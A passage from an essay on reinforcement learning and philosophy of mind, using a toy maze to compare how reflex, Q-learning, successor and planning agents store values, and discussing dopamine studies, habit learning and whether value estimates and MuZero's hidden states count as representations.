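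In the first test, the experimenter repeatedly places each trained agent in room L, where it goes forward and finds that X now gives a reward of 0. The reflex table has nothing to revise. The Q-learner lowers Q(L, forward) from 1 towards 0, but Q(S, left) stays at 0.9 because the agent has not moved from S to L since the change. The successor agent changes its reward for X to 0. At S, it then multiplies visits by rewards and gets 0.9 × 0 = 0 for left and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for right. The planner makes the same change to its list of rewards and gets the same totals.

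For the second test, the experimenter restores the original rewards and retrains the agents. Room L then leads to box Y, and room R to box X. Each agent finds this out by spending time in both rooms. The Q-learner changes its entries for L and R to 0.5 and 1, but again doesn't change its entries for S. The successor agent's rewards for X and Y are still correct, but its record of future visits after going left still has 0.9 for X. Only the planner uses separate entries for the moves out of the rooms when it chooses at S. It replaces these entries and gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for left and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for right.

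The table gives each agent's first choice back at S, with its totals for left and right where it has any.

| Agent | X stops paying | The rooms lead to each other's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex table | Left | Left |
| Q-learner | Left (0.9 and 0.45) | Left (0.9 and 0.45) |
| Successor agent | Right (0 and 0.45) | Left (0.9 and 0.45) |
| Planner | Right (0 and 0.45) | Right (0.45 and 0.9) |

An agent that switches when X stops giving reward must have stored where its actions lead separately from the rewards in those places, because it updated the rewards without changing where the actions lead. An agent that also switches when the rooms lead to each other's boxes must have stored the individual moves, or something from which it could work them out. The successor agent's failure to switch in this second case shows that its record of visits summarised old routes and could not be separated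 into individual moves.

Going left in both tests is much less informative. The Q-learner does so because it stored totals, and the reflex table because it stored no quantities at all. A policy trained by REINFORCE behaves like the reflex table. Even if it is still learning, its visits to L do not change its preference at S, because the algorithm adjusts only the choices made during the run. (The Q-learner's numbers might still contain information about the maze's layout that an outsider could recover, but the agent does not use it here.)

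Animals trained on a task for a long time often keep performing an action after an experimenter has made its outcome worthless. Stored action values would explain this, but so would a direct link from stimulus to response.

One more trial could distinguish the Q-learner from a REINFORCE agent with no baseline. After X has stopped giving reward, the experimenter lets the agent go from S to L and ends the run before it reaches the box. The Q-learner has learned that the value of L is now 0, so its error is 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and Q(S, left) falls. If X had still been giving reward, the error would have been 0. The REINFORCE agent gets a return of 0 from the interrupted run, so it does not update in either case.

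People do not fit neatly into any one row of the table. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used a multistep task to separate the influence of planning from that of model-free learning, and found both in people's choices. Activity in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had taken for a purely model-free error signal, also reflected both, in proportions that matched those in the choices. The planning component is good evidence that people store something about where actions lead. The model-free component is harder to interpret, because strengthening actions directly could produce much of the same behaviour as storing model-free values.

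### Dopamine as an error and as a learning rate

The best-known physiological evidence for stored values comes from dopamine. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews the proposed mechanism, in which an unexpected reward makes midbrain neurons release dopamine in the striatum. The dopamine activates D1 receptors on certain cells there, which strengthens the inputs that were active just before the reward. If the signal is the difference between actual and expected reward, something in the brain has to supply the expectation. But the signal strengthens a link between a situation and a response. An agent with a critic uses its temporal-difference error in the same way, to train a policy that contains no values. A reward prediction error is therefore evidence that the brain stores an expectation somewhere, but not that animals choose by comparing the values of actions.

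In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) review behavioural and neural findings that they think policy-gradient models explain more simply than value-based models do. They conclude that policy-gradient models are a "lightweight and compelling alternative" for explaining behaviour shaped by its consequences.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, go further and question whether dopamine carries an error signal at all. They trained nine thirsty mice whose heads were held still. In each trial, a half-second tone played, and one second after it ended the mouse received sweetened water regardless of what it had done. Over hundreds of trials the mice collected the water faster, partly by preparing during the delay and partly by reacting more quickly when the water came. The researchers fitted two models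 to this behaviour, a value-learning model and a REINFORCE-type policy model with the same number of free parameters. The policy model fitted better, by about 253 units of log-likelihood.

They then built a larger model in which dopamine determines how much the policy changes after a trial, while a separate performance error determines the direction. When they made the dopamine signal carry the error instead, the simulations collected water significantly more slowly. Recordings from the mice were also a poor fit for the simplest error theory, on which the response to a reward should shrink as the animal learns to predict it. The response to water in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, averaged 0.82 standard deviations in the first 100 trials and 1.16 in trials 700 to 800. The difference was not significant, but there was no sign of a decline.

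This is good evidence that dopamine can set a learning rate in this task, but it is less clear how far the result generalises. The mice only had to learn how to collect the water quickly, not which action earned it, and this suits a model that adjusts actions directly. The model also includes a prediction, because its performance error is the difference between the actual and predicted delay in collecting the water. The predicted delay is something like a baseline, but for the mouse's speed rather than the amount of reward.

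Other recent experiments suggest that dopamine does signal errors, but not always errors about reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release while rats learned about cues that had no value to them. Release tracked errors in predicting these cues and, later in the experiment, errors in predicting reward.

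### Habits without values

Policy gradients dispense with stored values but still need reward to decide which actions get stronger. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, remove reward from habit learning as well. They return to an older conception of habit, in which a stimulus triggers a response directly, and propose that taking an action is enough to strengthen it. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives equations for a habit model of this type, with a strength H for each action in each state:

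action taken: H ← H + α(1 − H)

action not taken: H ← H + α(0 − H)

With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0.5, three runs to the left in the maze would raise H for left to 0.75, 0.875 and 0.938, whether X gave a reward of 1 or none. Such a habit would persist through both revaluation tests.

H does not store value, but it does predict the agent's own next action. Over many trials, it comes to match how often the agent takes an action. It has a target, a rule that corrects it and an effect on behaviour, so it passes the four tests for a prediction.

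Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal in mice that behaves like the error in this rule. The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to a left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice turned towards the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as they learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, which made the movement unpredictable. It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the same region during a choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice as the session went on.

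In the same researchers' simulations, a model with only the repetition system kept choosing left and right at random, because it had always done so. A model with only a reward-based system learned the task, and a model with both learned it faster. The repetition system copied the choices that reward had already made frequent. In the mice, switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training and affected choices consistently only once the animals were performing above 65%.

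Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues for a similar division in people, with working memory in place of the reward-based system. The study covers seven datasets with 594 participants. In most of them, people used truthful feedback to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. Each block had two to six pictures, and larger blocks put more strain on working memory. Earlier models attributed the slower learning in large blocks to gradually updated values.

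Collins tested this by looking at people's mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys. If errors lower a stored value, somebody who has pressed one wrong key twice and the other never should be less likely to press the first than the second. In small blocks, people did tend to avoid the mistake they had made more often. In six-picture blocks, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included them. In two datasets, late mistakes in large blocks tended to repeat earlier ones.

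The best-fitting model combined working memory, which learns from outcomes but forgets quickly, with a slow repetition process that strengthens the tendency to press whichever key the person pressed, equally after "correct" and "incorrect" feedback. The result held for 34 people in a version where the right key brought positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. In simulations of a simple choice between two options, the repetition process performed at chance on its own. When working memory had half the weight in choosing, the repetition process acquired a good policy that looked as if reinforcement learning had produced it.

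These findings also count against policy gradients, at least as an account of the slow process. A REINFORCE learner with no baseline would learn nothing from mistakes that earn 0, and one with a baseline would learn to avoid them, so neither would strengthen them. The alternatives that Bennett and colleagues and Miller and colleagues offer are therefore competing explanations, and this experiment favours repetition.

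Collins's account still leaves room for values in human learning. The working-memory part of the model uses equations like those of reinforcement learning, so it arguably holds short-lived values. Collins also reports that a model with working memory, repetition and reinforcement learning fitted worse but could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and so does not rule out a contribution from reinforcement learning. Each choice received immediate feedback, so the experiment did not test how people learn when reward comes several actions later.

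### Does a running average of reward suffice?

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, think that this limitation has misled people about policy gradients. When each choice ends the trial, immediate reward and return are the same thing, so it looks as if reward alone guides learning. In a longer task, an algorithm that puts immediate reward in place of the return will generally learn a worse policy. They point to the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction that raises expected return as

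∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

where J is the expected return and Q(s, a) is the true expected return of action a under the current policy. REINFORCE uses the observed return as a one-sample estimate of Q. So the agent, they argue, needs values for learning though not for acting. Its values are "volatile", meaning that it does not keep them from one episode to the next. A Q-learner, by the same reasoning, has a volatile policy, which it derives from its values whenever it acts.

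Sripada similarly distinguishes between using value in the learning phase and in the decision phase. He also argues that an optimal policy conveys information about value because it shows which actions maximise value. This argument is much less convincing, since the maze's reflex table would then convey information about value too. Sripada's own definition of a common currency requires magnitudes, and the table has no magnitudes because it contains only "left".

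The agent needs more than a running average of reward, though a defender of value-free learning might reply that the average is enough. Suppose the agent updates its choice at S using immediate reward minus the average. Both moves from S give an immediate reward of 0, so the agent weakens whichever one it takes. These changes cancel out on average, so it never learns to prefer left.

The reply works if the agent also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of what it has just done. Let ρ be the average reward per move. When the agent goes left, its trace for that choice starts at 1, and on entering L the agent updates the choice by 0 − ρ. By the time it reaches X, the trace has faded to 0.9, and the update is 0.9 × (1 − ρ). The two updates add up to 0.9 − 1.9ρ for a run to the left, and to 0.45 − 1.9ρ for a run to the right. The agent subtracts 1.9ρ in both cases, as a baseline should.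 If it goes each way half the time, ρ is 0.375, so the total is 0.1875 for left and −0.2625 for right. The logit gap then rises by 0.225 per run on average, the same as under REINFORCE.

This agent learns to go left without ever computing the return of going left. Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge such variants in a footnote, noting that value can still be read out by a mathematical transformation and that the variants are not popular in models of behaviour. But that an observer can calculate a value does not show that the agent represents it, especially when the agent never makes the calculation. The theorem describes what the updates must equal on average, and this does not require anything inside the agent to stand for Q.

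Even in REINFORCE, it is doubtful whether an observed return counts as a stored value, because it records one past run and the agent uses it once, then discards it without correcting it. The running average is more like a prediction, because each new reward moves it towards what the agent can expect. So Fox and Loewenstein are right that this kind of learning involves expectations, but the expectation need not be about any particular action.

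A single average is a poor baseline when the agent's situations differ widely. Suppose half the runs take place in a second maze, where the boxes give rewards of 10 and 9. If the agent goes each way half the time, its average return over both mazes is about 4.6. Every run in the second maze is then better than average, and every run in the first is worse. In either maze, a single run shifts the preference between left and right by about 4 in one direction or the other, although the average change per run is less than 0.5. Separate baselines of 0.675 for the first maze and 8.55 for the second would remove this noise. These baselines are the values of the two starting states, and a critic learns such values.

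There is some evidence for both sorts of expectation. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports on a task where people chose repeatedly among four options. In the model that best described their choices, the value of the chosen option was overwritten with its latest reward, while the values of the others drifted towards a recent average. Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine release in the ventral striatum of mice in response to the cue grew over training. A running average cannot explain this, because the cue brings no reward and subtracting an average from zero cannot give a positive number. The growing signal suggests an expectation attached to the cue, unless dopamine there reflects something other than an error, as Coddington and colleagues propose. The mice could have such an expectation, which is a value for a state, without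 storing a value for either action.

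## When an internal state counts as a representation

A value estimate is about future reward. The claim that an agent represents its surroundings is stronger, because it requires something inside the agent that is about a room, a box or a position on a board. How much stronger depends on what "represents" means, and engineers and philosophers usually mean different things by it.

### Two uses of the word

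In machine learning, "representation" means any form in which a model encodes data internally so that it can work with them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives this definition and the example of an image classifier whose early layers respond to edges and whose later layers respond to parts of objects. Engineers call both sets of activations representations, and can compare, compress and reuse them without asking what would make one false.

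*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how strictly different researchers use the word "representation". On the loosest usage, which is common in machine learning, any non-constant function of some data represents that data. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Stricter researchers require the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could read. The strictest require that the system actually reads it. Baker and colleagues do not rank these usages, since they suit different kinds of research.

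Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks the loose usage no longer refers to anything of much theoretical interest. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

Philosophers generally reserve the word "representation" for a state with content, meaning it is about something and could be wrong about it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts this with information, which is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history and is always true. A thermostat beside a candle has accurate information about the heat at its sensor. Its reading is wrong only because its function is to respond to the temperature of the room. People give thermostats that function by using them to heat rooms, but nobody reads a maze agent's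 internal states while it runs, so any function those states have must come from somewhere else.

### A memory of which room

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for calling a network's activations a representation of some property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases them as follows. The activations must correlate with the property (information). The network must use that information to perform its task (use). And it must be possible to change the activations so that the network is more likely to mistake an input for one that has the property (misrepresentation).

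In the original maze, an agent doesn't need to remember which room it is in, because each room allows only one move. So suppose the two rooms look the same and each now has two doors. In L the left-hand door leads to box X, and in R the right-hand door leads to box Y. The other doors end the run without reward. On each run an experimenter blocks one of the passages out of S at random, so the agent visits both rooms equally often. Suppose also that learning has given the agent a memory cell, m, which is set to 1 when the agent turns left at S and to 0 when it turns right. The agent then takes the left-hand door if m is 1 and the right-hand door if m is 0.

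Yetman measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(m; room) = H(room) − H(room | m)

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The room is equally likely to be in either of two states, so H(room) is 1 bit. If m is perfectly reliable, no uncertainty remains and m carries 1 bit about the room. If m takes the wrong value on one run in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and m carries 0.53. The measure is symmetrical, so the room carries as much information about m as m does about the room. Nobody thinks the room represents the memory cell, so carrying information is not enough to make a state a representation.

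To test for use, an experimenter could change m from 1 to 0 while the agent stands in L. If the agent then takes the right-hand door, its choice depends on m. A spare copy of m that no other part of the agent reads would carry the same information but fail this test. In the original maze m itself would fail, since the agent would go forward whatever the cell contained. (Researchers carry out interventions of this kind on real networks too.)

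The same change also meets the criterion of misrepresentation, because when m is 0 in room L, the agent does what would be right in room R. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) similarly apply the three criteria to a small neural network and use a misrepresentation inside it to explain a wrong output.

However, the criteria only work once somebody has chosen the property. The cell m correlates with the room, but just as well with the way the agent last turned. Suppose the agent turns left at S, and the experimenter then switches it off, carries it to R and switches it on again. The cell still contains 1, which is wrong as a record of the room but right as a record of the last turn. The agent takes the left-hand door and gets nothing. Both readings imply the same behaviour, so more interventions on m would not distinguish them.

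If an internal state represents whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after an argument of Jerry Fodor's. Landau and Keren explain it with a brain state that dogs usually cause and that a horse causes one evening in poor light. We would like to say that the state misrepresents the horse as a dog, but on this view it correctly represents "a dog or a horse in poor light". A stronger correlation does not solve the problem, because the state would still correlate with several things at once.

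### What might fix the content

Reinforcement is central to Fred Dretske's solution. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. At first the bird pecks at many things. Pecking in that state brings food, so reinforcement connects the state to pecking. This happens because the state correlates with red pellets. Dretske holds that the state then has the function of indicating red pellets, which it can perform badly, and that it therefore represents them.

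The cell m fits this account quite well. Reward strengthened the link from m to the doors only because m correlated with something that mattered there. A thermostat does not fit, because a designer, not learning, gave its internal states their effects. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should give a state content if design and evolution do not, and Butlin accepts Dretske's view on this without fully defending it. Butlin objects instead that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that learned from correctly labelled pictures, also meets them, though it pursues no goal. This is a problem for Dretske's theory of agency more than for his theory of content, since a classifier might represent pandas without being an agent.

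Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, raises a more serious difficulty about how well a state must correlate with something to indicate it. In 1981 Dretske required a perfect correlation during learning, so a state represents whatever it perfectly correlated with in that period and can be wrong only later, in new surroundings. But real learners make mistakes throughout training, and much learning never ends. If m fails on one run in ten while the agent is learning, it does not indicate the room by this standard. Dretske later accepted weaker correlations, which allows for error but brings back the disjunction problem. A state that controls a bird's pecking may correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and reinforcement is sensitive only to how well each correlates with reward. Turner's example of the red object raised the same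 difficulty about goals.

Buckner proposes that a state's content depends on the agent's future instead of its past: it is whatever the state tends to carry better information about as a predictive learning system learns from its own prediction errors. Suppose the maze agent can smell a difference between the rooms. After the experimenter has carried it to R several times, it may learn to reset m by smell. If its errors would lead it to do this, the content of m is the room. Otherwise, there is much less reason to say that m was ever about the room. The answer then depends on the agent instead of on an observer's preference. But this test can't be applied to an agent that has stopped learning. Buckner also designed the theory for more flexible learning than simple conditioning, so it may not cover a memory cell.

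Another family of theories relies on resemblance. A map represents a city partly because distances on the map match distances in the city. Facchin's *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* defines structural representations as vehicles (physical states that carry content) that represent a target by mirroring its relational structure. The maze planner's entries mirror the maze because the entry for L leads to the entry for X as the room leads to the box. The cell m is a single bit, so it mirrors very little. Resemblance is also symmetrical and easy to find, so the system must exploit the resemblance for it to count as representation. The planner does this when it follows its entries from L to X to work out what going left is worth.

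In *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022), Butlin draws on artificial intelligence to argue that something is a model because of what it is about. Many philosophers think instead that mirroring is what distinguishes a model from a mere representation. The maze planner could store its transitions as a diagram, as a list in random order, or in a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. No part of the network need be laid out like the maze, yet all three stores give the same next state for every move, so the planner makes the same choices with any of them. Reinforcement learning researchers would call each store a model, because they define a model by what it gives the agent. A defender of resemblance could reply that the network's inputs and outputs, taken together, do mirror the maze. But so would any correct record of the maze,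 whatever its format, so this kind of mirroring can't distinguish models by their format.

Frances Egan holds that a computational theory, strictly speaking, specifies only the mathematical function that a mechanism computes and how the mechanism computes it. She regards statements about what the states represent in the world as an explanatory gloss. Scientists add this gloss to connect the computation with the ability they want to explain, and they choose it to suit their purposes. For the Q-learner, the theory proper would include the fact that the update rule estimates a discounted sum of rewards, while "it expects food in box X" would be gloss. A psychologist who studies memory for places could then say that m represents the room, and one who studies memory for movements could say that it represents the turn, without either being wrong. Egan's view is a reasonable description of how scientists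 talk. It also means that when the agent opens the wrong door in R, "it misrepresented the room" is gloss, and the explanation proper is that m was 1 and the agent was in R.

### Ramsey's challenge and the Watt governor

Ramsey introduced what philosophers call the job description challenge. Anyone who calls a state a representation should be able to explain what the state does in the system, beyond passing on the effects of a cause, that makes it one. The usual test case is the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s to keep their speed steady.

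The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. The arms are linked to the steam valve, and as they rise they close it, so the engine slows. When it slows too much, the arms fall and open the valve again. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and Ω the speed of the spindle, then

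d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r depends on friction. At a steady speed the rates of change are zero, which gives cos θ = g / (lΩ²). With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 turns a minute and about 60° at 60.

In 1995 Tim van Gelder argued that describing a centrifugal governor in terms of representation adds nothing to an explanation of how it works. The arm angle and the engine speed continuously affect each other, and the equations describing this interaction account for everything the governor does. The angle also matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily, because the arms lag behind when the speed changes.

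But the governor passes all three of Harding's criteria. The angle carries information about the speed, and the valve uses it. If somebody holds the arms at 44° while the engine makes 60 turns a minute, the valve stays as far open as it would at 50. Yetman's own account adds that exploiting the information should enable behaviour that holds up under small disturbances. The governor meets this condition too, because it keeps the speed steady as the load changes. So either the arms represent the speed, which some philosophers accept, or the criteria are too weak. On Ramsey's view they are too weak, because a detector like this only relays a cause. Speed raises the arms and the raised arms close the valve, and one can fully describe both steps without mentioning what the angle represents.

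The memory cell m is vulnerable to the same criticism. The turn at S sets m, and m opens a door. Unlike the governor's arms, m keeps its value after its cause has gone, which counts in its favour because Yetman thinks of representations as proxies for things that may not be present. But a vending machine's latch also stays open after the coin has dropped, and few people would say that the latch represents the coin.

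Ramsey does accept states that stand in for parts of something else within a simulation, and the planner's entries do this. To calculate the value of going left, the planner looks up its entry for L instead of visiting L. The entries stand in for the room and the box in this calculation, which is useful only as long as the entries match them.

Value estimates are harder to classify. A frozen Q-learner could be described as a relay from past rewards to present choices, but while a Q-learner is learning, it also uses its estimates in place of returns it has not yet received. When it enters L, this bootstrapping puts the discounted estimate for L into the update formula, where an agent that waited for the end of the run would put the actual return. The estimate is therefore literally a stand-in for that return, and a good one only if the two are close.

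### Representations that aim at reward

*Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to argue against radical enactivists, who explain action without representations. The enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin give the example of chasing and grasping a swirling leaf. They think that such an action is directed at the leaf but does not involve representing it.

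Rusanen and colleagues begin from the premise that value estimates guide action, together with forward models in agents that have them. A forward model gives the likely next state for a state and an action. In their simplified version, where rewards belong to states, the agent picks the action a with the largest

Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An agent that chooses in this way can evaluate an action it has never tried, as long as its model covers that action. It does not have to rely on what worked in the past.

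Rusanen and colleagues' next premise is that these internal states are not detectors. In the late 1950s researchers found cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark moving dots, and these "fly detectors" became philosophers' standard example of representation. In a detector, an object causes a stimulus, which triggers the state. A value estimate also depends on the agent's reward function. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat, and more rewarding for a hungry monkey than for a full one. The states in a forward model concern futures that may never happen, so there is no object in front of the agent to trigger them. They add that these are futures of the algorithm's "synthetic environment", the set of states its designer specified, and not of hands and leaves as such.

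The third premise is that the algorithm's internal states should be judged by how much reward the agent gets, not by how accurately they describe the world, because the algorithm's purpose is to find a policy that earns reward. The conclusion is that value estimates and forward models are goal-directed representations. If so, enactivists cannot establish that grasping a leaf requires no representation just by showing that it requires no detailed inner picture of the leaf.

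Their main evidence for the third premise is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, was given the rules of each game and used them to work out the position that would follow each legal move. MuZero has to learn a substitute for those rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the three functions it uses. The first turns observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action and gives the next hidden state and a reward. The third takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value estimate. MuZero searches ahead using only these hidden states, without a simulator of the game.

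*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the program, states that a hidden state does not have to match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen or the board. Rusanen and colleagues quote this passage, and their version ends by saying that hidden states may represent the environment in whatever way is relevant "to maximize current and future rewards". In the 2019 preprint, the corresponding words are "predicting current and future values and policies".

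The difference matters because the preprint's wording makes prediction the standard, and the training procedure supports that wording. Training compares the rewards MuZero predicted with the rewards it received, its value estimates with what followed, and its move probabilities with those its search produced. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce the mismatches. None of these comparisons measures how well MuZero played. Its play improves because the search finds better moves than the network's first guesses, and the network then learns to predict them. So training corrects MuZero's states for inaccurate predictions, though not for inaccuracy about the board, even though MuZero is the best example for the view that states need only earn reward.

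### If success is only reward, what counts as a mistake?

The third premise would be weak even without MuZero. If reward were the only standard, a state that led the agent to the most reward could not be wrong, whatever it contained. The frozen, greedy Q-learner with 10 added to both its values still went left and earned the maximum reward. Judged by reward, its estimate of 10.9 is as good as 0.9, although no route has a return of 10.9.

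An estimate can also be accurate when the outcome is bad. Suppose box X gives a reward of 2 on half the runs and nothing on the rest. The estimate of 0.9 is then exactly right as an average, and a run that ends with an empty box does not make it wrong. Yetman similarly points out that somebody who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. Likewise, an agent that took the wrong door for each value of m would never get any reward, even though m tracked the room perfectly. It is more natural to say that this agent misuses an accurate record, which is why Baker and colleagues treat misuse as a separate kind of failure.

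Reward can explain why an agent has value estimates without being the standard for their accuracy. Similarly, a shop keeps accounts to make money, but an entry that doesn't match what is in the till is wrong whether or not the shop makes a profit that year.

Hutto and Myin could accept the third premise and draw the opposite conclusion. They allow that evolution and learning can direct an organism's responses at things in its surroundings, but deny that this gives its states correctness conditions. They argue that information is only correlation, and a correlation is neither true nor false, so a naturalistic theory still has to explain where content comes from. In their view, a state that steers an agent towards reward and has no other standard is directed but has no content. Rusanen and colleagues reply that a fly might manage without representations, but a human, who has to combine several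 senses and plan ahead, may not. This may explain why people need complicated internal states, but complexity does not give those states correctness conditions. Rusanen and colleagues also concede that no appropriate philosophical account of these representations exists yet.

One possible defence uses Ruth Millikan's distinction between indicative and imperative representations, which they mention in a footnote. An imperative representation, such as a motor command, concerns how the world should be, so it can go unfulfilled without being false. This fits the reflex table's entry "left", which the agent fails to carry out if it slips, but it does not fit a value estimate. The number 0.9 is not a command, and the agent may hold an accurate estimate of 0.45 for an action it never takes.

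Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, offers another defence. Scientific models are often false, since they leave out or distort much of what they model, but scientists value them because they support useful inferences. Pesonen suggests also judging mental representations by whether they are adequate for a purpose. This works well for a planner with a simplified map, which can be good enough for choosing a route. But the estimate of 10.9 is also adequate for a frozen agent that only has to go left, and so is the reflex table's entry. The planner differs from both because one can draw further conclusions from its entries, for example about what would happen if the rooms led to each other's boxes, and those conclusions can be false. Adequacy for a purpose therefore seems to need at least a rough notion of accuracy.

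A better reply to Hutto and Myin rejects the third premise for value estimates. Rusanen and colleagues define value as expected return, so an estimate of it has a correctness condition. They also rightly point out that rewards have no correctness conditions, but this doesn't undermine the reply, because reward is what the agent estimates. Similarly, a forecast of a temperature can be true or false even though the temperature itself can't be. The dependence on the organism isn't a problem either. A cat and a monkey can have different estimates for the same lump of sugar and both be right, because each estimate is about that animal's own return.

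Buckner's approach, if it extends to such simple learners, gives this reply some support, since temporal-difference errors tend to bring the estimate closer to the return and to nothing else in particular. The disjunction problem is also less severe here than it is for the frog, where one has to choose between flies, food and dark specks. The Q-learner's update rule includes the reward signal and the discount factor, which fix the quantity that the estimate settles at. Hutto and Myin could still say that the rule explains only why the estimate settles there, and that settling there is different from being true. But then they would need to explain what more a correctness condition requires, when there is a definite quantity, a gap between the estimate and that quantity, and a process that responds to the gap by closing it.

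A problem with this reply is that the estimate is about a sum of the agent's own future reward signals, and many philosophers think a representation has to be about something further out in the world. Facchin holds that a vehicle counts as a representation only if its content is both determinate, so that it represents one thing and not a disjunction, and distal, so that it represents an object in the world and not the state of a sensor.

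Facchin applies this and other conditions to a simple robotic "brain", which tries to predict its sensory inputs and moves so as to make some of its predictions come true. The robot is an example of predictive processing, a theory that the brain works to reduce prediction errors, and not of reinforcement learning. Many philosophers think that predictive processing explains cognition by means of representations. Others had already objected that the individual items the theory posits, such as predictions, are only detectors or biases. Supporters of the representational reading answered that the representation is the whole generative model, the structure that captures how the world produces sensory inputs. Facchin therefore takes the conditions from these supporters' own commitments and checks whether any of the robot's components satisfies them all. Facchin concludes that none does, and that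 the components instead contain a practical mastery of how the robot's movements change its inputs. Facchin also concludes that the argument would hold even if one vehicle could have several contents.

Value estimates would fail the same test, at least if reward is a signal inside the agent. But one of Facchin's two reasons for requiring distal content does not apply to them. Facchin argues that a state with proximal content could never misrepresent. If a sheep causes the state that dogs usually cause, and the content is only "dog-shaped image on the retina", the content is correct, because there was such an image. This argument works when a state's content is whatever caused the state, but a prediction is about something that has not happened yet and so cannot have caused it. The Q-learner's 0.9 would be wrong if the return averaged 0.5, even though the return is only a sum of signals. The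 robot's predictions of its next sensory input can be wrong in the same way.

Facchin's other reason is that cognitive scientists ascribe distal contents, as when they say that part of the brain represents faces rather than face-shaped images. This is a good argument against the claim that the robot's generative model represents the objects around it. It is less effective against the more modest claim that a value estimate represents return, which is often what neuroscientists mean when they say that neurons encode expected reward.

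MuZero's hidden states differ from its value estimates, and resemble a policy's logits, in that no particular numbers are the correct ones. If every number in the hidden states were doubled, and the dynamics and prediction functions halved the numbers before using them, all the predictions would stay the same. The hidden states may still have content, just as a sentence can have meaning even though it can be translated into different words. But any correctness condition has to come from what the other functions compute from them.

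Suppose a program like MuZero learned the original maze, but somebody painted the walls of each room red or blue at random before every run. The program could use the same hidden state for a red L and a blue L without error, because colour doesn't affect reward. If it used the same hidden state for L and R, at least one value estimate would be wrong, because their values are 1 and 0.5. Training would therefore give L and R different hidden states, and the search would use the difference. If glare on the camera then made L look like R, the program would enter the hidden state for R and estimate a value of 0.5 when the true value was 1. That estimate is clearly wrong, but whether the hidden state is also wrong about the room is the disjunction problem again, because the state had correlated equally well with being in R and with being somewhere worth 0.5.

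Designers can change this by adding training objectives. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports on MuZero models for two board games and three Atari games that were trained together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into observations. The models were also trained to match the hidden states they predicted to those they computed from the observations that actually followed. They played slightly better than ordinary MuZero models in the board games, while the effect varied across the Atari games. If a hidden state in such a model decodes to the wrong board, it is wrong by the standard of the model's own training, not only by an observer's expectations.

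## Whether predictive language only renames reward maximisation

A critic could accept that value estimates have correctness conditions and still doubt that predictive language is useful. To this critic, saying that the agent "expects success on the left" is only another way of saying that it maximises reward. A new vocabulary merely relabels an old one if we can translate it back without loss and it adds no claim about mechanism, learning or behaviour.

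The charge that predictive language only renames reward maximisation fails against the Q-learner's value estimates. We make a claim about mechanism when we say that the agent stores these estimates, and a claim about learning when we say that an empty box will lower them. Neither claim follows from "it maximises reward", in any of the three senses of that phrase. The critic has a better case against theories that describe all choice as inference, because theorists have proved that inference and a form of reward maximisation lead to the same policy.

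### Working backwards from success

Usually we ask which action will lead to success. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews an approach that turns the question round. In control as inference, one assumes that the agent succeeded and works out which action it probably took. To do this, theorists add an invented yes-or-no variable, O, which is 1 if the agent behaved optimally, and let its probability rise exponentially with the return:

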